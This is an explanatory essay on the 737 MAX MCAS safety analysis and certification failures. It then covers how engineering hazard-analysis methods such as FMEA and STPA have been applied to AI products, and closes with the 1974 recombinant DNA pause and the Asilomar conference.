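2. It read the angle of attack from one sensor. If the angle exceeded a threshold, which depended on speed, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
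3. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the angle still seemed too high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

When the sensor works, MCAS stops by itself, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack. If the sensor is stuck at a high reading, lowering the nose does not change the reading, and MCAS can keep activating. The pilots could stop this with two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings.

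Boeing at first intended MCAS to act only at high speeds. Flight tests then showed unacceptable handling close to a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds too and move the stabiliser further. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, said MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

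### Why Boeing chose a mild class

Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation according to how the aircraft was flying. It rated an activation as "major" in the normal flight envelope, which covers the speeds and attitudes of ordinary flight. This rating applied to the kind of activation that occurred in both crashes. Boeing used the stricter "hazardous" class for a wider range of conditions that airliners seldom enter.

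The probability of a hazardous failure must not exceed 1 in 10 million per hour. Boeing also factored in a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in conditions where the failure would be hazardous. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a limit of 1 in 10,000 per hour for the system itself, which a single sensor could plausibly meet. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that engineers do not normally use it in this calculation.

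The "major" rating depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. The NTSB found that Boeing assumed they would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately use trim to remove the extra force on the control column, and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

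Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. In ten seconds, the stabiliser would move two and a half times as far.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no study to support the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The three-second part of that figure goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It appears in guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much slower responses, even to events the pilots were expecting.

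Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but without most of the warnings that would make a real failure confusing. The engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. So the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, but they did not get the other warnings that a false angle-of-attack reading produces. On a real flight, the control column would also shake to warn of a stall, and messages would appear because the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed.

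Other parts of the analysis had gaps that made this one harder to notice. Certification of a modified aircraft focuses on what has changed and what the change affects. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so they received little new attention even though MCAS relied on them. Boeing's separate study of combined failures considered one sensor failing completely while the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated that case as catastrophic, so it saw no need to update the study when it added MCAS. It never examined the milder and more likely case of one false reading, which by then was enough to activate MCAS.

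Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would restore the trim after each. It did not revise the written safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because it considered high speed the critical case. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the redesign and that its classification had not changed. But the international reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later software. Even a careful repeat of the simulator test would probably have produced the same result if it again left out the alarms.

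### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished left-hand sensor to a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right-hand one, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised what was happening, and the crew used the cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported the speed and altitude warnings to maintenance but not the stabiliser problem.

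A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning. The control column began to shake as they took off, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time, but the last few corrections were too small, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The MAX kept flying, so passengers' safety still depended on pilots diagnosing the fault quickly.

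Four months later the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. After a second activation the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still far out of position, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. With the motor disconnected, pilots can move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, which gets harder the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim. The recorder shows two brief movements of the electric trim about half a minute before the crash, which suggests that the crew had turned the switches back on. MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived, killing 157 people.

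The pilots on these three flights responded in different ways, none of them as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assessment "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of several simultaneous alerts on pilots. The board did not rule out other factors, such as training and experience. A properly repaired sensor or a fuller logbook entry might also have saved the Lion Air flight. But a hazard analysis for an airliner has to allow for bad repairs and tired or inexperienced crews, since both are normal in worldwide service.

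### What people at Boeing had noticed

The effect of the alarms looks like a miss. Boeing had not tested it, and investigators did not report that anyone there had warned about it in those terms. Several other weaknesses were unheeded warnings. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found these in Boeing's internal records:

| Date | What staff observed or asked | What followed |
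|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". | At least six internal documents repeated the finding between 2015 and 2018. Boeing did not tell the FAA. |
| December 2015 | An engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. | MCAS went into service using one sensor. |
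| June 2016 | After a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, one engineer raised the danger of false sensor data and another asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. | Colleagues discounted the concerns. One replied that he did not think it was a safety matter, though a pilot fighting MCAS could end up badly out of trim. |

The 2012 finding is the most serious. In a test without the extra alarms, Boeing's own test pilot took more than twice the assumed time to respond, and the delay moved the consequences from the second-mildest class to the worst. The test involved the early, high-speed version of MCAS, and one slow response does not show how often pilots would be slow. Still, it was a good reason to measure how quickly ordinary airline pilots respond, or to choose a design that did not depend on a quick response.

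The committee's Democratic staff searched some 600,000 pages after the crashes, so hindsight may make the 2015 question look more striking than it was at the time. That is less of a concern with the 2012 result, because engineers kept copying it into the MCAS requirements documents. Yet Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said he had not known about that result when he approved the 2016 redesign. He said he also had not known that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly, and that he had relied on his engineers' advice.

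Boeing also had financial reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 of the aircraft, included a discount of at least $1 million on each if the FAA required such training. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The staff planned to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system. In March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

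### Letting the manufacturer certify its own work

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf, rather than checking every part of a design itself. Most aviation authorities do something similar because the manufacturers employ much of the available expertise. Boeing's unit for this had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, who were responsible for five Boeing aircraft families.

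At the start of the MAX project the FAA delegated approval of about 40% of the certification plans to a unit within Boeing. It delegated more as work progressed, including the safety documents that covered MCAS, which it had first kept for itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that delegation does not make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays closely involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS, because Boeing had spread its description of the system over several documents, had not updated some of them after the redesign, and had submitted its hazard assessment too late for the FAA to influence the design. The reviewers believe that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can test that judgement, but it is plausible, because the weaknesses were easy to understand once someone set them out together.

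The employees who act for the FAA still work for Boeing. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. One of these employees had asked the 2015 question about the single sensor, and at least four knew about the 2012 simulator result. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them had passed the result to the FAA. Boeing's procedures made this difficult by requiring these employees to try to resolve problems inside the company first.

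More staff at the FAA would not have solved everything, because its managers could ignore warnings too. On a separate question, whether debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, managers approved the design even though at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, had advised that it did not comply with the rules.

### Boeing's and the FAA's accounts

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, it said its employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name over many years, and had described it as new. It also said no rule had required it to share the documents containing the 2012 result. The committee accepted that Boeing had not concealed the existence of MCAS from regulators, but accused it of downplaying the system.

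A company can tell a regulator that a system exists without explaining how it can fail. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had been deceptive about MCAS with the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The international reviewers agreed that both had followed the rules for modified aircraft, but questioned whether some other parts of the design complied. In May 2019 Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, acknowledged to Congress that MCAS should have been classed as a safety-critical system. If the certification did comply, the case against the rules is stronger, because they let a manufacturer assume that pilots would respond in four seconds when nobody had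 shown that airline pilots could.

### What has changed

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors instead of relying on one and stays off if they disagree, so safety depends much less on pilots reacting quickly. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column alone. Pilots must also train in a simulator before flying the MAX.

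In September 2019, the NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other airliner manufacturers to recheck any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time accounting for all the alerts a fault could produce. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions, require their use, and set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

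Congress adopted some of these ideas in a law passed in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, and how it can fail. The FAA may not delegate key safety findings on a critical system until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. This review addresses the central mistake with MCAS more directly than a stricter probability limit would, although the FAA still needs enough specialists to carry it out.

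In 2024 the FAA made the severity classes and probability limits more consistent across an airliner's systems and tightened the rules on faults that can go undetected. A large certification project takes about five years, so almost all the airliners flying in 2026 passed their assessments under the older guidance. Another rule from 2024 requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, a formal programme for finding and reducing risks throughout the company. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply.

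## Applying engineers' hazard analysis to AI products

Boeing's analysts wrongly predicted what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake because they misjudged how pilots would respond. Many AI products also depend on a person's response, such as a doctor deciding what to do about an alert. Since the early 2020s, several research groups have tried engineers' methods of hazard analysis on these products. Fault trees are hard to apply because engineers need a failure rate for each part, and usually nobody knows how often a model will make a particular kind of mistake. The researchers have mostly used two other methods. In one, analysts score the ways each part could fail. In the other, they map who controls what and look for gaps in that control.

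### Failure mode and effects analysis

American military engineers developed *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) in the middle of the twentieth century, and NASA and the car industry later took it up. The analyst starts with the parts of a product and works up to the harm they could cause. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the steps, which are roughly these:

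1. List everything the product or part has to do.
2. For each function, list the ways it could go wrong. These are the *failure modes*.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. List the checks that could reveal the failure in time, and score detection from 1 to 10, where 10 means that the failure is very hard to detect.
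6. Multiply the three scores to get the *risk priority number*, and deal with the highest numbers first.

Rismani and colleagues print the detection scale in reverse, which would move easily detected failures up the list.

Consider software that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two rows of the analysis might look like this, with invented scores:

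| Failure and effect | Severity | Cause | Occurrence | Chance to notice | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert for an infected baby, who gets treatment late and may die | 10 | The baby's signs differ from those in the training data | 3 | Nurses may see symptoms | 6 | 180 |
| Alert for a healthy baby, who has an unnecessary blood test | 4 | The developers set a low threshold for alerts | 9 | The test is negative, but the baby has already had it | 5 | 180 |

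A possible death and an unnecessary blood test get the same priority because the method multiplies the scores. The scores are *ordinal*, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is two and a half times as bad. If the team had labelled the worst severity 20 instead of 10, the severities would have stayed in the same order, but the first row would have scored 360.

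Multiplying the three scores causes other problems too. Raising an occurrence score from 1 to 2 doubles the risk priority number, whereas raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 11%. Because each score is a whole number from 1 to 10, the risk priority number has only 120 possible values between 1 and 1,000, with none between 900 and 1,000. A small disagreement about one score can therefore move a failure a long way up or down the list. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the number in their joint handbook with a rating of how much each failure needs further action. A simpler fix is to sort failures by severity and use the other two scores only to break ties.

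The list of failures is useful even if the team discards the numbers. But analysts usually consider one failure at a time and assume that everything else works. People can also be harmed when no part has failed. For example, a doctor who has already answered ten false alerts that night may ignore the software's correct warning about an infected baby.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

In 2004 Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that accidents result from inadequate control, whether or not any part has broken. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which she developed with John Thomas, applies this idea. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and work back to the people and machines that could prevent them. A *loss* is harm to anything valued by the people affected, so it can be wasted time as well as injury.

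Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a sepsis alert that a team in the Netherlands was developing for premature babies. A linear regression model estimates a baby's chance of sepsis before doctors suspect it, so that they can test and treat the baby sooner. The doctor makes the final decision.

The first step is to list the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. The researchers named four losses: death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation, and a breach of the patient's privacy. The hazards included a model that was not accurate enough, an output that doctors could not interpret, and a misdiagnosis. Analysts also choose a *system boundary* to limit the analysis to things that somebody inside it can control. The researchers separately analysed preparing the data, building the model, and using the alert in the hospital.

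The second step is to diagram the *control structure*. A controller is a person, team or program that acts on something and receives feedback about it. Each controller also has a picture of what it controls, and that picture may be wrong. In the hospital, the doctor orders tests for the baby and learns about the baby's condition from the results. To draw the diagram, the researchers had to ask whether doctors were allowed to ignore the alert. If they are, the alert just gives them more information. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the software partly controls the doctor, and the hospital needs another way to catch the software's mistakes.

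In the third step, the analysts take each control action and ask whether harm could follow if it is absent, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. Any answer that leads to a hazard is an *unsafe control action*. The study names the timing of the blood test as one place where poor control could lead to a fatal misdiagnosis. For a doctor's decision to test a baby, the four questions might produce these answers:

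| Problem with the action | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Absent | The doctor sees an alert for an infected baby and orders no test. |
| Wrong | The doctor orders a test that cannot detect the infection. |
| Mistimed | The doctor waits for symptoms before ordering the test. |
| Wrong duration | The doctor stops testing after one negative result, although the alerts continue. |

The same questions apply to the people who build the model. In one of the study's examples, the data team chooses input variables that already reflect doctors' suspicions. If the records show which babies had a blood test for infection, for instance, the model could predict sepsis well on old records by detecting that a doctor was already worried, but it would give no early warning in the hospital. Testing its accuracy on the same records would not reveal the mistake.

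The last step is to identify *loss scenarios*, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. In one scenario from the study, a doctor does not understand the reason for an alarm and orders the wrong test. The analysts turn each scenario into a requirement, such as that the alarm must show the measurements that triggered it. They then repeat the analysis on the new design, because a more detailed display gives doctors more to misread.

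STPA directs analysts' attention to how the doctor understands the alert, which they could easily overlook if they only listed software failures. The analysis can still rest on wrong assumptions. If Boeing's engineers had used STPA, its last step might have led them to ask what pilots would see and hear after a sensor failed. But if they trusted the four-second response time, they could have used it in the new analysis too.

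### Evidence from students and practitioners

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis. Each of three groups of seven used every method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. The students had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

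| Method | Average share of all the requirements listed | Average share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA produced significantly more than either of the other methods and took significantly longer. The students found all three about equally easy to understand and use.

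The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners write longer and more varied lists of requirements with STPA, but weak evidence that their products would be safer, because nobody checked whether the requirements would have prevented accidents. The figures are also less impressive than they look. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared the lengths of the lists and counted a requirement twice if two methods produced it. Per minute of work, STPA yielded only about 10% more requirements than FMEA. Each group handed in one joint report for each task, so every figure in the table is an average of three reports. The categories in the second column came partly from Leveson's own book, which may have favoured her method.

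There is less evidence for AI products. Besides the sepsis alert, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed a program that learns to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. They concluded that STPA's steps work for AI with a few changes, and turned their version into a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety. The main change is that analysts search more widely for losses, consulting published lists of social harms and the communities a product affects. For the image generators, the losses included creativity and diversity. In one scenario, an employee responsible for ethical review had too little time to check the training data before launch, and the developers ended up with a poor safety filter.

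Four graduate students tried a draft of the guide, and their comments helped make it clearer. The study shows that people can apply STPA to AI, but not that they find more problems that way, because the researchers did not compare the guide with another method or with ordinary brainstorming. They also warn that a company could use a careless analysis to justify an unsafe design.

Practitioners seem to like the idea of using these methods but are less sure they could put them into practice. In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then about ten minutes discussing it. The participants did not carry out either analysis, so their views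 were first impressions. The researchers concluded that both methods could give useful structure to work that was often improvised. One product manager said that sociologists think about harm while engineers think about failure, so even agreeing on what to look for took time.

Most of the obstacles came from incentives and a lack of authority. Companies reward product teams for launches, some ethics reviews are voluntary, and the people who find a problem may have no power to fix it. An ethics analyst described the job as "work that can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch". Boeing had a similar problem when word of its test pilot's slow response did not reach the chief engineer.

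### Letting language models write the lists

STPA takes so long partly because each step can multiply the number of cases to examine. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 control actions. Asking four questions about each action can produce 80 unsafe control actions, and considering four types of scenario for each of those can produce 320 loss scenarios.

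A language model can write such lists cheaply. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes that developers use one for parts of a modified STPA and make the important judgements themselves. The researchers tried this on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the assistant. They identified 20 kinds of people and organisations with a stake in the product, including local businesses and the bodies that manage the trails. From these they derived 145 losses, and from the losses 1,159 hazards. The model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2, and helped the researchers merge the hazards into 50.

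The example is most useful where the researchers examined their own safeguard, a dashboard they had added so that an operator could monitor the chatbot. Using STPA's questions, they noticed that nothing ensured the operator would look at it, or keep looking after a run of false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms, and a monthly meeting with the operator. A developer might have thought of all this without STPA, but many monitoring systems fail because operators ignore them. Hong and colleagues support their proposal with only this one example, and they did not compare the results with an expert's analysis.

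Raeisdanaei and colleagues checked the quality of a model's suggestions. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

The score for the scenarios is too high. The researchers had included some hazards from other systems in the prompt, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. One described a satellite that could not send back its scientific data, although the system under analysis was an aircraft's brakes. The judges marked all 22 as useful. Without them, 27 of the 50 scenarios count as useful, which is close to the results of two earlier studies, where about half or fewer of a model's suggestions were correct. The braking system also came from the STPA handbook, so GPT-4o's training data may have included a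 worked analysis of it. Newer models would probably stay closer to the subject. The judges' leniency is more worrying, because the proposal relies on people to reject bad suggestions.

### Two tools made for AI

Researchers have also built tools for AI teams that have no time to learn a full method. One is AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI), from a group that included several Microsoft researchers (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023). The user describes a planned product, such as software that screens job applicants. GPT-3, an early language model, lists the people the product might affect, including applicants' families and future applicants. The tool then pairs each group with each kind of mistake the software could make. For each pair, it writes a story that stops partway through a sentence. In one, for example, you are an applicant, the software has wrongly judged you unqualified, and you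 may be harmed because... Paid online workers and GPT-3 each finish the sentence.

The researchers tried AHA! on five imagined products, for hiring, lending, moderating social media, monitoring employees' messages and diagnosing disease. They collected 4,113 answers and judged only 7% to be nonsense or not harmful, though the rest could still include harms that were trivial or very unlikely. People and GPT-3 together identified more kinds of harm than either did alone. For the lending software, they produced an average of 13.7 kinds of harm per affected group, compared with 9.0 from people alone and 10.3 from GPT-3 alone. Part of this increase must come simply from having more answers.

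It was also useful to consider each type of mistake by the message-monitoring software separately. Answers about missed abuse more often involved demeaning or stereotyping people, while answers about false accusations more often involved lost jobs and opportunities.

Nine professionals with experience of responsible AI then reviewed the results. All found plausible harms that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten about the stress on human content moderators. Several worried that the tool would replace thinking up harms with reading through hundreds of them, and some wanted teams to brainstorm first and use AHA! only as a check.

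AI Mismatch is meant for an earlier decision, whether to build the product at all. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Mismatches* that many harmful products were bad ideas from the start, because they needed better performance than anyone could realistically achieve. The researchers studied 774 cases: 261 that involved harm, 449 case studies from industry, and 64 widely used applications, such as Apple's Siri. From these they derived seven grids of nine squares each.

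The three main grids compare:

- the performance the product needs with the performance the team can expect;
- how unequally it will perform for different groups with how much that inequality matters;
- how often it will make errors with how severe the consequences will be.

The other four help a team fill in the main ones, and cover the quality of the data, important facts missing from it, users' tolerance of errors, and how hard errors are to detect and correct. If a product falls in a high-risk square, the team should change the idea or drop it.

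Saxena and colleagues tried the grids on three pairs of existing systems. One pair came from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which used public records in two ways. The first system scores reports of child maltreatment to help staff decide which families to investigate. A mistake can separate a family unjustly or leave a child in danger, so the system needs excellent performance, and the patchy records make that unlikely. The second system identifies families with newborns who might benefit from extra support. Moderate performance is enough here because a mistaken offer does little damage, families can refuse it, and families the system misses can still get basic services.

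This helps explain why similar predictions can be dangerous in one product and fairly harmless in another. It is a weak test of foresight, because the researchers already knew which systems had caused trouble, so hindsight bias may have influenced where they placed each one. The study also gives no figure for how often the grids would rule out a product that turned out well.

To test either tool better, a team could record its predictions before launch, wait two years, and count how many of the predicted harms occurred and how many other harms it had missed. Neither study did this, so the professionals' surprise at AHA!'s suggestions is evidence that the tool broadens people's thinking, but not that its predictions are accurate.

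### Cost, priorities and open-ended uses

A company that changes its software every week will find it hard to fit in a full STPA. Automation reduces the work of writing the lists, but somebody still has to read them. It is better to match the effort to the possible harm. Reviewing 320 scenarios is reasonable for software that influences the treatment of premature babies. The makers of a hiking chatbot could limit their analysis to injuries and breaches of privacy.

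Long lists also make it easy to prioritise the wrong hazards. From their 50 hazards, Hong and colleagues chose three to address: poor personalisation, no monitoring dashboard, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They left out the hazard that the chatbot might recommend trails in dangerous conditions, which could kill someone. The researchers only wanted to illustrate a method, but a team launching a real product could easily make the same choice. STPA partly addresses this problem because analysts link every hazard to a loss and can start with the hazards that could lead to deaths.

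One professional who reviewed AHA! wanted it to rate the severity of harms, and another objected that any rating would reflect somebody's values. Buçinca and colleagues advise caution about automating that judgement, and they are right that people should make it. But teams do have to make it, because most teams with a thousand unranked harms and a launch date will ignore nearly all of them.

General-purpose models pose a more basic problem, because analysts cannot list the losses from uses they have not imagined. The sepsis alert has one purpose and a known group of users, whereas the same language model may help one person plan a hike and another interpret a blood test. Analysts can instead examine each product that companies build on the model. The possible harms of the hiking chatbot, which runs inside ChatGPT, are fairly easy to name. But this approach leaves out everyone who uses the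 general chatbot directly, and the maker of a hiking product cannot repair the underlying model.

Another reply is to analyse the developer's decisions, which are limited in number even if the product's uses are not. In their study of image generators, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon looked at how developers set the threshold of a safety filter and whether the people who prepared the training data heard from those who used it. Analysts could examine a release decision in the same way, by asking who can stop the release and what evidence reaches them. This approach seems more promising for general-purpose models, although it is better at exposing weak decision-making than at predicting a particular harm.

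Neither reply deals well with deliberate misuse. An occurrence score treats failure as random, but someone who wants a model's help with a crime can keep rewording the request until it works. AHA! concentrates on the software's own mistakes, and Saxena and colleagues excluded deliberate misuse from their cases. Developers usually rely on red-teaming to address deliberate misuse.

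## Recombinant DNA and GPT-2, two releases slowed by feared harms

Sometimes the people who build a new technology can imagine a serious harm but cannot estimate how likely it is, so they may hold the technology back while they look for evidence. Biologists did this in 1974 with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, and OpenAI did it in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. Neither technology caused the feared harm in the next few years, but later evidence supports part of each fear.

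### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found a simpler way to put foreign genes into bacteria, so many more laboratories would soon be able to try similar experiments.

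In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The signatories had no power to enforce the pause, but scientists seem to have respected it.

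They also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, according to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues.

### Matching the precautions to the risk

About 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. None of them could calculate the probability of an accident, so they sorted experiments by judgement into four levels of risk and let most of the work resume under precautions that became stricter at each level. The organisers set out the scheme in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). In simplified form, it looked like this:

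| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from a frog or an insect into bacteria | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from a mammal or a bird into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing into the room, weakened bacteria |
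| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, bacteria proven unable to grow outside the laboratory |

The participants ranked frog DNA as less risky than mammal DNA because mammals are more closely related to people, and their DNA seemed more likely to contain viruses that could infect humans. They considered some experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes, too dangerous for any laboratory of the time.

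The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Somebody could carry bacteria out of a sealed room on a sleeve, but that matters less if the bacteria soon die outside. In a fault tree, an AND gate would join the failures of the room and the weakened strain, since an accident requires both. Researchers at the University of Alabama took more than a year to produce a strain that met the requirements. The strain needed nutrients that it could not get in the human gut.

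The organisers had a strong reason not to prolong the pause. Although nobody had yet put the technique to practical use, they expected it to "revolutionize the practice of molecular biology", according to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975).

### How the American rules were relaxed

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued its first rules for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. It based them on the Asilomar scheme, as the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* notes, but made some of them stricter than the scheme. The rules applied only to research it funded, so companies could ignore them, though most said they would comply.

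Over the next few years, four kinds of evidence persuaded the NIH that it had overestimated the risk:

- **Survival in people.** In 1975 British researchers reported that volunteers had swallowed K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. It disappeared from their guts within about a week.
- **Expert judgement.** In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a germ that causes epidemics, because a successful germ needs many properties that K-12 lacks.
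- **Basic biology.** Also in 1977, researchers discovered that the genes of animals contain long interruptions, which animal cells cut out before using the instructions. Bacteria cannot do this, so most animal genes would not work in them.
- **A direct test.** NIH scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice. In results published in 1979, the bacteria did not infect them. Some preparations of the joined DNA did infect mice by injection, but far less efficiently than the virus itself.

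The NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules at the start of 1979 and again in 1980. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments with the K-12 strain of E. coli.

The polyoma experiment is the best of this evidence because the researchers deliberately created the feared hazard in a high-security laboratory and measured what happened. But it tested only one virus in one weak strain of bacteria, and critics said that the NIH generalised too far from it. They also pointed out that the experts at Falmouth had agreed only about epidemics, and that a strain unable to cause one might still make a laboratory worker ill. The historian Susan Wright later argued that commercial and foreign competition also influenced the decision to relax the rules.

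In the decades since, ordinary recombinant DNA experiments have caused no known outbreak. That record is more convincing than any evidence available in 1979, and it suggests that the strictest early rules for these experiments were unnecessary.

The rules also slowed useful research, as the testing of medicines does. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to take its work to a British military laboratory with the required containment. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. A rival group avoided the strictest rules by making the gene chemically, and its method led to the human insulin that people with diabetes began using in 1982.

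### What the conference left out

The Asilomar organisers limited the agenda to laboratory hazards. They excluded biological weapons and altering human genes, partly because they thought four days was too short to settle even the technical questions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. Nearly everyone who voted on the precautions wanted to use the technique or worked with people who did.

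In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. After several months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards. It took longer than the scientists had but reached a similar conclusion, which weakens the argument that only specialists could have handled the decision.

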